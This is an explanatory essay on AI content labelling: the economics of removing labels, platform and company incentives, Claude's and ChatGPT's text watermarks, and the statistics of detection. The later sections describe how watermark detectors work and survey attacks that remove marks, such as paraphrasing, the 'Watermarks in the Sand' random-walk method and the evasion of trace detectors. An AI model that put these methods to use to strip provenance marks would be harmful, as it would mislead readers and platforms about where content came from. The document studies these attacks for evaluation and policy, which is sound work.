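Suppose an illustrator would earn $10 more from a picture without its AI mark. Removing the mark costs $0.10, the platform has a 2% chance of noticing, and the penalty is $100. The expected penalty is $2, which brings the total expected cost to $2.10 and leaves the illustrator $7.90 better off on average. Removing the mark stays profitable until the chance of being caught reaches 9.9%, or 9% if the platform also takes back the $10 when it catches the illustrator.

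The platform could instead raise the penalty. With a 2% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $495 to deter this illustrator. It also has to grow with the gain from omitting the label. By Wang and Liang's estimate, a Kickstarter project that would raise $10,000 without a disclosure would raise about $4,000 less with one, so a $100 penalty would not deter its creator even if Kickstarter caught every offender.

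If each post carries a 2% risk of detection, a creator who strips the labels from 100 posts has an 87% chance of being caught at least once. If the platform closes the account after the first offence, an illustrator with a large following could lose years of income, while someone using a throwaway account loses almost nothing and can open another. Account bans therefore deter established creators much more than anonymous ones, who may be the greater concern.

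### When a platform wants disclosure

Wu and colleagues also let the platform decide whether to require disclosure. In their model, human-made content has a quality of 1 and costs the creator *c* to produce. AI content has quality *v*, which can be above or below 1, and costs a fraction *δ* of *c*. The platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue. Viewers who know that content is AI-made value it at a fraction *f* of its quality, and *f* varies by creator. The detector's accuracy is *β*. A creator caught hiding AI use keeps a fraction *k* of the value of openly labelled work and pays a penalty *p*.

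The table shows the case where AI matches human quality at half the cost, using the values from Wu and colleagues' charts (*r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6, *k* = 0.8). In this case, the creator's audience gives labelled work 60% of its full value, which is close to what Wang and Liang found for money raised on Kickstarter.

| Creator's choice | Formula for profit | Profit with no penalty | Profit with a penalty of 0.2 |
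|---|---|---|---|
| Work without AI | 1 − *r* − *c* | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Use AI and disclose it | (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc* | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc* | 0.23 | 0.15 |

This creator hides the AI use if there is no penalty and goes back to working by hand if there is one, so the rule stops the concealment without producing a label. A writer whose readers discounted labeled work by only 6%, roughly the loss in the creative-writing experiments, would disclose even without a penalty.

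The platform benefits when creators like the one in the table give up AI. It takes a share of revenue, so it gains nothing when creators cut their costs, but it loses income when they switch to AI and viewers value the result less. By Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 60% of creators in this example use AI if the platform relies only on its detector. If the platform requires disclosure and sets a high enough penalty, only 36% use AI, and all of them disclose it. The platform's income rises by about 5%, while creators' total profit falls by 11%.

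Wu and colleagues conclude that mandatory disclosure benefits a platform only when AI content is of intermediate quality and saves an intermediate amount of money. If AI content is poor or saves little, few creators want to use it, and a disclosure rule discourages them further without attracting more viewers. If AI content is much better than human work, the platform wants more of it and loses income whenever a label lowers its value. In the example, mandatory disclosure reduces the platform's income by about 3% when AI quality is raised to 1.6. Disclosure also hurts the platform when AI content is better than human work and the savings are very large, because most creators then use AI whatever the rule, and disclosure mainly adds labels that put viewers off.

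The model leaves out one burden on honest creators. Its detector misclassifies human work and AI work at the same rate, 40% in this example, but Wu and colleagues assume that a free appeal always corrects the mistake. Real appeals take time, and creators may be unable to prove they used no AI.

### Honest reasons to remove a label

Some people remove labels without wanting to deceive anyone. A label may make minor AI help look like AI authorship. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* gives the example of researchers who write a paper themselves and use an AI model to tighten the prose. Readers could not tell from a watermark in the final text that the argument, evidence and claims are the researchers' own. An artist who paints over an AI sketch has the same problem if the watermark survives. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, raises a similar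 concern about Anthropic's watermark for AI-generated text, which marks text the same way for non-native English speakers and disabled people who rely on AI tools as for everyone else who uses them.

Readers distinguish between kinds of AI help if told what the AI did. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) reports that disclosure lowered ratings of essays and stories, especially when AI had generated new content. A label that says only that AI was used hides this difference. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research by Altay and Gilardi that linked scepticism towards AI-labelled headlines to the assumption that AI had done all the work. A journalist who used AI only to translate an article may therefore lose as much trust as someone who generated the whole piece. Naming the task in the label would be fairer, and Wang and Liang's results suggest that it would also reduce this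 loss, which would give people less reason to strip the label.

Other people need to remove a record because it could identify them. Masnick retells a scenario from *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report by WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports AI transparency rules. A documentary filmmaker who uses no AI gives her name and email address when she installs her editing software. By default, the software adds these details to the Content Credentials of every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, not realising that the file contains her name.

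A file can also expose its maker without naming anyone. WITNESS warns that a government could use the places, times and device details recorded in an activist photographer's published pictures to trace the photographer's movements over several months, even if no single picture contained anything sensitive.

C2PA has tried to separate the record of how a file was made from the identity of its maker. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) reports that C2PA removed references to people from its core standard in January 2024. A separate working group is now developing ways to attach verified identities, which may come from social media accounts or government documents such as driving licences. In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA warns that governments could use identity certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists.

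The standard also lets people delete some sensitive details while keeping the rest of the record, but Kaye and Dixon warn that individual products may not follow its privacy guidance. The filmmaker would also have to know the details were there. If she is unsure what her software has recorded, her safest choice is to delete the whole manifest, even though that also removes evidence that her footage is real.

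## What AI companies and platforms gain or lose by labelling

Someone has to attach a label to AI content before a creator can strip it. AI companies attach most of these labels, and platforms decide whether readers see them. Both pay for labels that mostly benefit other people.

### Who pays for a mark and who benefits

When an AI company marks its text, teachers, editors, readers and even rival AI developers benefit. The company pays for the engineering and may lose customers who want to hide their AI use. Economists call such benefits to outsiders positive externalities, and they expect companies to supply too little of whatever produces them.

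Competition adds to the problem. Suppose two AI companies each earn $100 million a month from writing tools, and marking costs a company $1 million. Each company that marks makes AI text easier to identify, which is worth $3 million to each of the two in public trust and cleaner training data. If only one of them marks, $10 million of business moves to the other. One company's monthly earnings are then:

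| | Rival marks | Rival does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company marks | $105 million | $92 million |
| Company does not mark | $113 million | $100 million |

The company earns more by not marking, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both marked than if neither did. A rule requiring both to mark solves this, as long as customers can't switch to an alternative. If each company loses more than $5 million to a supplier the rule doesn't cover, or to open-source models that people run themselves, both end up worse off than if neither marked.

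If customers don't mind the mark, a company that marks alone loses none of them and earns $102 million, so it has a reason to mark without being told to. This may be why OpenAI put hidden watermarks on images but not on text in May 2026, before the EU's marking duty took effect that August. People often hand in an essay or a client report under their own name, so a detectable mark in text threatens them more directly than one in an image. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI already knew the duty was coming.

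### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI had a working text watermark for nearly a year before deciding in 2024 not to release it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. The detector had a 99.9% success rate, according to internal documents reported by Economy Middle East. OpenAI cited technical problems and user concerns. Among other things, it worried that a watermark might hurt people who use ChatGPT for harmless purposes, including non-English speakers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*.

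Two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023 also point to a commercial reason not to label. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the results. The global public, which would benefit from an AI detection tool, favoured the idea by four to one. But among ChatGPT's own users, 69% thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

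Willison concluded that watermarking was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because anyone determined to cheat could use another company's model. The survey only loosely supports the claim of a competitive disadvantage. Users had to imagine a rival without a watermark, and it is easy to say one would use a product less. The survey did not measure how many would actually switch.

### Anthropic marks Claude's text

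Anthropic provided a partial test in August 2026. In July, it had signed the EU's transparency code for AI-generated content, which had about 190 signatories, including other large AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported on 12 August that new Claude models would put a hidden pattern in their text and signed metadata in their files for customers worldwide.

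The mark uses word choices that hardly matter to the reader, such as whether to call a cold day "grey" or "overcast". A language model normally makes these choices with a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude instead uses a secret key and the few preceding words, so anyone with the key can test whether a passage follows the pattern. The company compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is no different for them, but someone who knows pi could later work out where the moves came from.

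Anthropic assured customers that the mark cost nothing extra, did not affect quality and could not identify a person or conversation. It also admitted that the mark could not distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A light proofread might leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, while a translation is marked throughout because Claude chooses every word. Axios pointed out that a press office that used Claude only to tidy or translate its own release could end up with an AI mark on it.

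Claude's new watermark infuriated some customers. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) reports that dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that Business Insider interviewed four of them, including one who had been paying for a plan that starts at $100 a month. The four used Claude for work such as coding, research, editing and translation, and some feared trouble with clients or employers who restrict AI use. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some users admitted they did not want clients or teachers who expected human work to find out they had used AI.

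Apparently few people left. Anthropic said it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. Gizmodo suggested that the protest might be a blip, since people regularly announce on X that they are leaving AI companies, and some of those cancelling also gave an unrelated news story as a reason. Some may not have received marked text at all. Press reports dated the marking to 2 August, but Anthropic's post of 14 August still referred to "future" models.

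This suggests that the 30% in OpenAI's survey is a poor guide to behaviour, especially as dissatisfied customers could have switched to ChatGPT, whose text had no watermark at the time. However, Anthropic made its statement within days of the announcement, so it could not have covered people who left later, used Claude less without cancelling, or never signed up. It also did not cover what customers would do once their clients could check for the mark.

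Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, objects that Anthropic went further than the law seems to require. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it had no durable way to restrict the mark to one region. The objection did not change the policy, and Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models. By early December 2026, every model listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* supported text watermarks in Anthropic's own products, and nearly all supported them through the main cloud providers too.

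### The market for removal tools

Within days of the announcement, the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer released a free program called Watermarks Remover. Its first version took about five hours to build, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*. The program had more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 13 August and more than 14,000 about a week later. US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. Another developer reported that a similar tool had 8,500 users in a day, but Business Insider could not verify the number.

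Meyer told Business Insider that he supports content attribution but objects to this method because it "treats authorship as a binary thing". The researcher whose own paper gets an AI mark after a model has tightened the prose has much the same complaint.

At first, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the tools worked, because Anthropic had not released a detector, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). Many of the tools removed metadata or hidden characters, but Claude's text watermark contains neither. Some developers, including Meyer, admitted that the part of their tools meant to remove the watermark itself did not yet work. The Next Web later described a version of Meyer's tool that targets the watermark's word pattern but doesn't guarantee its removal.

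The stars are therefore evidence of interest in removal, but little evidence that it works. They don't even count users, since developers also star projects just to find them again. Like Akerlof's car buyer, someone looking for a remover cannot tell a working tool from a useless one. SC Media also warned of a security risk, since many people are eager to install software they cannot check.

A public detector would let anyone check text for the mark, but it would also help people develop ways to get round it, the law and technology researcher Konrad Kollnig told Business Insider. Anthropic has so far opened its detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and schools, and to some business customers. Ordinary readers therefore gain nothing directly from the mark, and customers who want to hide their AI use have less to fear from it.

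Secrecy may also explain why earlier text watermarks caused so little fuss. Masnick notes that Google apparently marked text from its Gemini models before Anthropic's announcement. When Google DeepMind tested watermarking on some Gemini users, their ratings of the answers did not change significantly. OpenAI reports a similar result from tests in ChatGPT. Customers who object to a text watermark evidently do so because they know it exists and that somebody may look for it, not because it makes the writing worse.

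### Cheaper ways to mark

OpenAI limited its losses from labelling by watermarking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only for users in the EU. It announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. "We are not making text watermarking a global default at launch," the company said, as quoted in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

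OpenAI had supported the EU code since June, so it was deciding how far to go beyond it. Someone in New York can still produce unmarked text and publish it to readers in Paris. Business customers can choose whether to mark their text, so those with the most to hide can leave the mark off. As the theory predicts, OpenAI marks text where every large competitor has the same duty and holds back where customers could leave for a rival. But OpenAI says it is cautious because text watermarks are still unreliable. In its own tests, a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text found the mark in 69% of Spanish passages and only 42% of Romanian ones. Those results came before OpenAI strengthened the signal for languages where it was weaker.

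Anthropic's claim that it could not limit its mark by region looks weaker after OpenAI did so two months later. But the cases differ somewhat, because OpenAI limited the mark by region in its own products, where it presumably has a good idea of where users are. It made the mark optional for businesses that pass the text on to their own customers. Anthropic marks both kinds of text by default.

Google took a different approach to reducing the drawbacks of labelling for customers. It made its visible watermark optional but kept the hidden one. Bonk (2026) reported the change on 14 August in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. The change covers images, videos and music from several Google models, according to a Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates* (2026).

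A visible mark harms the customer most, because the audience sees it at once. Google can drop it and still identify its own output and point to a machine-readable mark. The change hurts viewers who scroll past a picture and never think to check it. They may not have lost much, since anyone who wanted to deceive them could already remove visible marks, which mostly stayed on the work of people with no strong reason to remove them. In 2025, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites offering to remove the visible mark from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2.

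| Mark | Where it appears | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude text watermark | Worldwide | Approved organisations and some business customers |
| ChatGPT text watermark | EU only | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Text watermark for businesses using OpenAI's models | Wherever the customer turns it on | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Google's hidden image watermark | Worldwide | Anyone, through the Gemini app |
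| Google's visible mark | Wherever the user keeps it | Anyone who sees the content |

The marks that customers have most reason to fear are either optional or hard for outsiders to check. None of these companies has both a compulsory text watermark and a detector that anyone can use.

### How often platforms show the label

Readers see a label on a marked image or video only if the platform displays one. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, whose owners had all promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled videos from its own tool but no other AI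 videos.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since October.

These percentages probably overstate coverage, the share of AI content that still shows its mark when a reader sees it. Indicator used well-known generators whose owners had joined the labelling effort, and did not try to hide anything. Including unmarked content from open-source models, or content whose marks people had stripped, would lower the share. However, the audits were meant to test automatic labelling, and many honest creators tick the disclosure box themselves, which would raise the share.

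### Technical failure or unwillingness

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the first audit and told Indicator that labelling would improve over time. But after the second audit, Brendan Quinn, who heads IPTC, said that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

Some of the failures do look technical. In the second audit, whether a platform labelled a file depended partly on the device Indicator used to upload it. No company would choose such a rule, so the most likely explanation is that some upload routes lose the metadata before the platform reads it.

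Other labels were missing because the generator had apparently never marked the file. Images and videos from Meta's AI site did not seem to contain Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta may have fixed this since, as InfoQ (2026) listed it in August 2026 among the companies that use C2PA metadata. The missing credentials can explain only part of Instagram's result in March. If its 105 images came equally from the three companies, 70 were from Google and OpenAI, and Instagram labelled at most 15 of those.

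Failing to display a label is harder to excuse. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases, the platform has successfully read the data and decided not to tell its users. A company also cannot blame poor coordination with rivals when it fails to label content from its own generator.

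A test in China suggests that platforms can label AI content quickly when the law requires it. In *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026), an investigation for the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, reporters posted AI-generated pictures of handmade jewellery on several social platforms without disclosing this. Every platform labelled the unaltered pictures within ten minutes. The test was small, and the platforms had more information to use than Instagram did, because Chinese law also obliges AI companies to put metadata in the files. Still, large platforms can clearly read a mark in an unaltered file.

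If a mark is no longer in an upload's metadata, a platform has to look for it in the pixels. Experts told the reporters that doing this for every upload would take a great deal of server capacity and slow down posting. Those demands could explain why a platform relies on metadata, but not why it would overlook metadata it has received.

The evidence fits neglect better than deliberate obstruction, though the result for readers is much the same. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". A missing label costs the platform almost nothing, whereas a fault in its advertising system loses money immediately, so engineers will fix the advertising first.

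### Who wants labels, and on what terms

Advertisers give platforms a direct reason to leave labels off. If the click rates in the NYU and Emory study apply to the same adverts, a platform paid by the click would lose up to about 42% of its income from an AI advert by labelling it. But advertisers also need viewers, who may leave if their feed is full of cheaply made AI videos.

Some platforms have begun to act on that second concern. Axios reported in August 2026 that LinkedIn was testing a button for posts that seem like "AI slop", that Substack had built in an AI detector from the company Pangram, and that Snap had stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed. These platforms want to know what is AI-generated to manage their feeds, but they don't necessarily need to tell readers. A rule like Snap's also gives creators a new reason to strip the provenance mark before posting.

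News publishers would gain from labels on other people's fakes and from reliable records on their own photographs. Their interest in text labels is less clear. An editor in the EU who uses ChatGPT to shorten an article may now get marked text back, as Abu-Fadel points out, and the mark does not show how much of the work was the reporter's. Newsrooms can apply for Anthropic's detector, but OpenAI currently limits its text detector to research, academic and similar institutions that study the technology.

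Businesses that sell AI-written or AI-illustrated material may need marks to meet their own legal duties, and Anthropic lets some of them use its detector for this purpose. OpenAI offers a service that other companies can build into content review and safety work. Marks are useful to these customers, unlike the freelance writer who fears that a client will find one. An AI company that sells mainly to large businesses may therefore lose less by marking than one that depends on individual subscribers.

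An insurer that receives a photograph of a dented car, or a bank that receives a scanned document, has an obvious reason to check for AI marks and would probably pay to do so. That money could help cover the cost of marking. But OpenAI currently offers its image, audio and PDF checks free, with usage limits. It grants higher limits for public-interest work such as fact-checking, but not for commercial fraud prevention. The company says strict limits protect the service against misuse. Unlimited checks would also make it easier to test whether an attempt to remove a mark had worked. A fraud department can still make a small number of checks, but the customers who might pay most for detection cannot yet buy it in bulk.

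Marks can also help AI developers keep model-written text out of their training data, which they want to do because a model that learns from large amounts of other models' output can get worse. A company can use its own key to filter out its own marked text, and this is more useful the more of the web's text its models have written. It can't recognise a rival's text this way because, as Anthropic explains, another company's watermark would use a different key and perhaps a different method. To filter one another's output, companies would have to share detectors, which they could do without giving readers access.

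## How far marks can be removed

A detector is useful only if the mark is still there when somebody checks. Signed metadata is often missing by then, since ordinary copying and uploading can remove it. A linked watermark can be used to recover the metadata, but only if the watermark survives.

Some content cannot carry both a watermark and metadata. Young and colleagues note that there is still no robust watermark for black-and-white images with no greys, and that C2PA metadata can be attached to text only inside files such as PDFs and Office documents. A paragraph pasted into an email can carry only one kind of hidden mark, a watermark in the wording.

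### How a detector finds a text watermark

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Other text watermarks, like Claude's, use a secret key to influence which token the model picks. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an early design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Software combines the key with the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change as the text goes on, so no token is always green.

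Someone with the key can rebuild the lists for any passage and count the green tokens. Unmarked text also contains some by chance. If the green list covers a share *γ* of the vocabulary, an unmarked passage of *N* tokens should contain about *γN* of them. When the detector counts *S*, the test statistic is

**z = (S − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ)).**

The numerator is the surplus over chance, and the denominator is the size of a typical chance fluctuation. As *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, the detector then converts *z* into a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. It flags the passage if the p-value is below a chosen limit, such as 1%.

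Claude's watermark follows the same logic but picks words differently. According to Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, the key assigns each candidate token a series of ones and zeros, and the candidates compete in a knockout tournament in which a one beats a zero. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a passage and compares the result with a threshold. Each check takes little compute because it doesn't require the prompt or the model.

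### Short, factual and edited text

Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and watermarked text comes out 60% green wherever the model can choose freely. If each word is one token, the average results are:

| Watermarked text | Green words expected by chance | Green words found | *z* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, free choice of wording | 50 | 60 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 400 words, free choice of wording | 200 | 240 | 4.0 | 0.003% |
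| 400 words, half of them with no alternative | 200 | 220 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 400 words, one in ten later replaced | 200 | 224 | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| 400 words, one in five later replaced | 200 | 213 | 1.3 | 10% |

The surplus grows in proportion to the length of the text, but chance fluctuations grow only with its square root, so a text four times as long has twice the *z*. With a limit of 1%, the detector flags the typical 400-word text and misses the typical 100-word one. The formula is an approximation that works best for long texts. For 60 green words in 100, it gives 2.3%, while an exact calculation gives 2.8%.

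Factual text gives weaker evidence of a watermark because the model has fewer plausible next words to choose from. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Newton's most famous work, "Mathematica" has to follow "Principia". *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives a formula for one round of a tournament like Claude's. The winning token scores a one with probability ½ + (1 − *C*)/4, where *C* is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the candidates. If "grey" and "overcast" are the only candidates and are equally likely, *C* is 0.5 and the probability is 12.5 percentage points above ½. If one word has a probability of 99%, the increase is only about half a point.

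Changing one word can ruin the scores of several, because each word's score also depends on the words before it. If the key uses the four preceding words, a score survives only if all five words are unchanged. Replacing a share *δ* of the words at random therefore leaves (1 − *δ*)⁵ of the surplus, which is 59% after replacing one word in ten and 33% after one in five. The detector can't separate the surviving scores from the ruined ones, so the ruined ones dilute the rest. Delbianco and colleagues calculate that a mark in a 4,000-token text can withstand the replacement of about 20% of the tokens, but that a company that overlooked this dilution would put the limit at 36%.

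They also simulated how often a cautious detector would confirm the mark after an editor had replaced one token in ten. It confirmed 90% of marked texts of 3,200 tokens but only 24% of those of 200 tokens, and most of the other short texts gave an inconclusive result. The EU's transparency code requires its signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, so the requirement covers texts much shorter than those in which the detector could dependably confirm the mark. The simulation used a simplified watermark and random replacements, and did not cover paraphrase or translation.

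A negative result can be badly misleading. When Delbianco and colleagues calibrated the detector on unedited text and then tested it on text with 15% of the tokens replaced, it failed to detect the mark in 80% to 99.8% of marked documents. Anthropic warns users of its detector that Claude may have written a text even if the detector finds no mark.

### Why detectors cannot simply be more sensitive

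A more sensitive detector would catch more edited text, but it would also flag more people who never used AI. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that false alarms can already be more common than advertised. An advertised false-alarm rate of 1% is often an average over all the keys a company could have drawn. The company uses only one key, and if that key's green lists include many common word pairs, the detector will flag human writing too often for as long as the company keeps that key.

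Dao and colleagues tried 1,000 keys for each of several text watermarks. For every watermark, some keys had a false-alarm rate above 1.5% on at least one kind of text. The type of detector they believe Google uses for SynthID did worst. After they calibrated it on ordinary web pages, it flagged on average more than a third of unwatermarked Python code. The companies have not published the exact details of their detectors, so the real ones may do better.

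Dao and colleagues recommend lowering the p-value limit from 1% to 0.0025% for watermarks whose chance behaviour is known mathematically. This kept false positives under control for every key they tested. Most watermarks lost little detection power on passages of 1,000 tokens, but more on shorter ones. At the lower limit, even the unedited 400-word text in the example above would narrowly escape detection.

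When marked text is rare, even a detector with a very low error rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, imagine a million documents, of which 1,000 have a watermark. A detector that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A school or platform that punished everyone flagged would be wrong in more than half of cases.

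### The impossibility theorem

So far the editor has changed words blindly. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied deliberate attempts to remove the mark. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the content noticeably worse, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that, under certain assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible even if the attacker has no key and does not know which method the company used.

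Only a small share of the good answers to a request can count as watermarked, because otherwise the detector would flag text the model never wrote. If the request is for an essay, the good answers are all the essays that would earn the same grade. An attacker can keep making small changes to a watermarked answer and reject any that lower its quality, which turns it into one good answer after another. After enough changes, the result is close to a random good answer, which is probably unmarked.

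The premise that few good answers count as marked is hard to dispute. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which revisits the theorem, also lists a bounded false-positive rate among its formal assumptions. A company could avoid the theorem's conclusion by letting its detector flag a large share of all good writing, but then nobody could rely on the detector.

The attacker must also be able to judge quality. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing one, and that the watermarked model can act as the judge. They respond to the objection that automatic judges make mistakes by arguing that the attacker may accept a slightly worse result, and that judges will improve along with the models. If they are right, progress since 2023 has favoured the attacker.

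A better objection is that equal quality is not enough for everyone. A student may be happy with any essay that gets the same grade, but someone who needs a faithful translation, or a fake photograph of a particular person in a particular place, has to keep the content as well. Zhang and colleagues say that their attack does not preserve meaning. The theorem is therefore more worrying for essays and spam than for work that depends on its exact content.

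The last premise is that small changes have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a series of them can lead from any good answer to any other. This fails for a request with only one right answer, such as the solution to a set of equations. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an answer cannot carry a watermark anyway, since a watermark also relies on having many acceptable alternatives. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how many changes the attacker needs. The proof assumes that the result stops depending on the original answer reasonably fast, but does not establish this for real essays or pictures.

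Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks. It lowered the average *z*-score from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6, too low for even a lenient detector to flag. GPT-4, used as an outside judge, rated the original texts only slightly better. But the comparison included only texts where the attack had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed without spoiling the text.

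Delbianco and colleagues point out that the theorem rules out a universal guarantee but does not make every existing watermark useless. They also cite a limit on detection that applies even without a deliberate attacker. The limit depends on *d*, a measure of how different two kinds of text are, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for completely distinct. Even the best detector ranks a random text of one kind above a random text of the other with a probability of at most ½ + *d* − *d*²/2. If editing leaves marked and unmarked text with a *d* of only 0.2, no detector can rank such pairs correctly more than 68% of the time.

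### What tests of removal have found

Images have more room for a watermark than text does, because many pixels can change without anyone noticing. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that the developers of Google's image watermark tested it against 30 changes, in categories such as colour, noise and overlays, most of which happen to pictures in ordinary use. In *MarkNull*, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the same watermark against deliberate attacks on 20 images and found that it withstood one attack but failed against stronger ones.

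Attacks also vary widely in effectiveness. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, tested five removal methods on 150 images each, using an experimental watermark. One method removed the mark from a single image, another from 96, and the other three from all 150. Without access to a detector, a person could not tell whether their method had worked, much like the people who downloaded untested removers for Claude's watermark. For this reason, Young and colleagues want companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public.

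Most tests of text watermarks involve paraphrasing the text. *SAMark* (2026) compares ten existing designs with a new one that ties the mark to meaning instead of individual words. The new design's mark survived best under most attacks, and its lead grew as the attacks became stronger, but its developers ran the comparison. AI companies' current text watermarks still work word by word. Young and colleagues consider every text watermark vulnerable to paraphrase.

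Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely, but replacing every word will. It adds that people could then dispute whether the text is still AI-generated. That argument is fair if a person did the rewriting, but much less so if another AI model did.

### Traces of removal

Most of these tests count a removal as successful if the detector no longer finds the mark and the picture still looks good. Goonatilake and Ateniese object that the person removing the mark wants the picture to pass as an ordinary one, which it may not do if the removal leaves a recognisable pattern of its own.

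A separate detector was trained to recognise the output of each of six removal methods. Each detector caught at least 99% of the processed images when set to wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary ones. This was true even for the method that almost never removed the watermark. Differences in file format or file size did not explain the result.

For five of the methods, the researchers then checked whether each image had lost its mark, stayed close to the original and escaped the trace detector. Of the 750 images, 317 lost the mark and stayed close to the original, but only one of those also escaped the detector. The method based on Zhang and colleagues' theorem removed every mark but kept only 64 of its 150 images close enough to the original, which supports the objection that an image of equal quality may not preserve the original's content.

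For each of 30 images, Goonatilake and Ateniese also used a search to choose among many altered versions, with substitute detectors favouring those that looked unprocessed. In 26 cases the watermark was gone, but the real trace detector caught the image. The other four images escaped the trace detector but still had their watermark. In another experiment, nearly all the images tuned to fool a fixed trace detector did so, but a newly trained detector distinguished them perfectly from ordinary pictures. An investigator who can retrain a detector therefore has an advantage over one whose detector never changes.

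These results are less reassuring for an ordinary platform. The detectors were trained on examples of the removal methods they were meant to detect, and nobody knows how well they would detect a new one. For the method that Goonatilake and Ateniese studied most closely, re-saving the image as a JPEG cut the detection rate to 70%. They also proved that a remover could leave no trace in an idealised model, although they do not know how to build one for real images.

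False alarms are the bigger practical problem. If 1,000 of a million uploaded images have been through a known remover, a detector with the rates above finds about 990 of them and wrongly flags nearly 10,000 others. The trace also shows only that someone processed the image, since a real photograph put through the same software would have it. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore recommend using traces to decide which images to examine further, not as proof of wrongdoing.

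### Measuring how much AI content circulates

Susser and colleagues propose a less demanding use for watermarks, which is to estimate how much AI content there is on a platform or in a field without judging any single item. They compare this to testing a town's wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident.

A watermark too weak to flag single posts can still reveal what share of a large collection is marked. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts, each 100 words long, have the watermark from the earlier example. The typical marked post has a *z* of only 2, too low to flag at the 1% limit. But the full 100,000 words contain about 52,000 green ones, 2,000 more than expected by chance, which gives a *z* of 12.6. If every post were marked, the surplus would be 10,000 words. The observed surplus is a fifth of that, so the estimated share is 20%, with a margin of error of about three percentage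 points.

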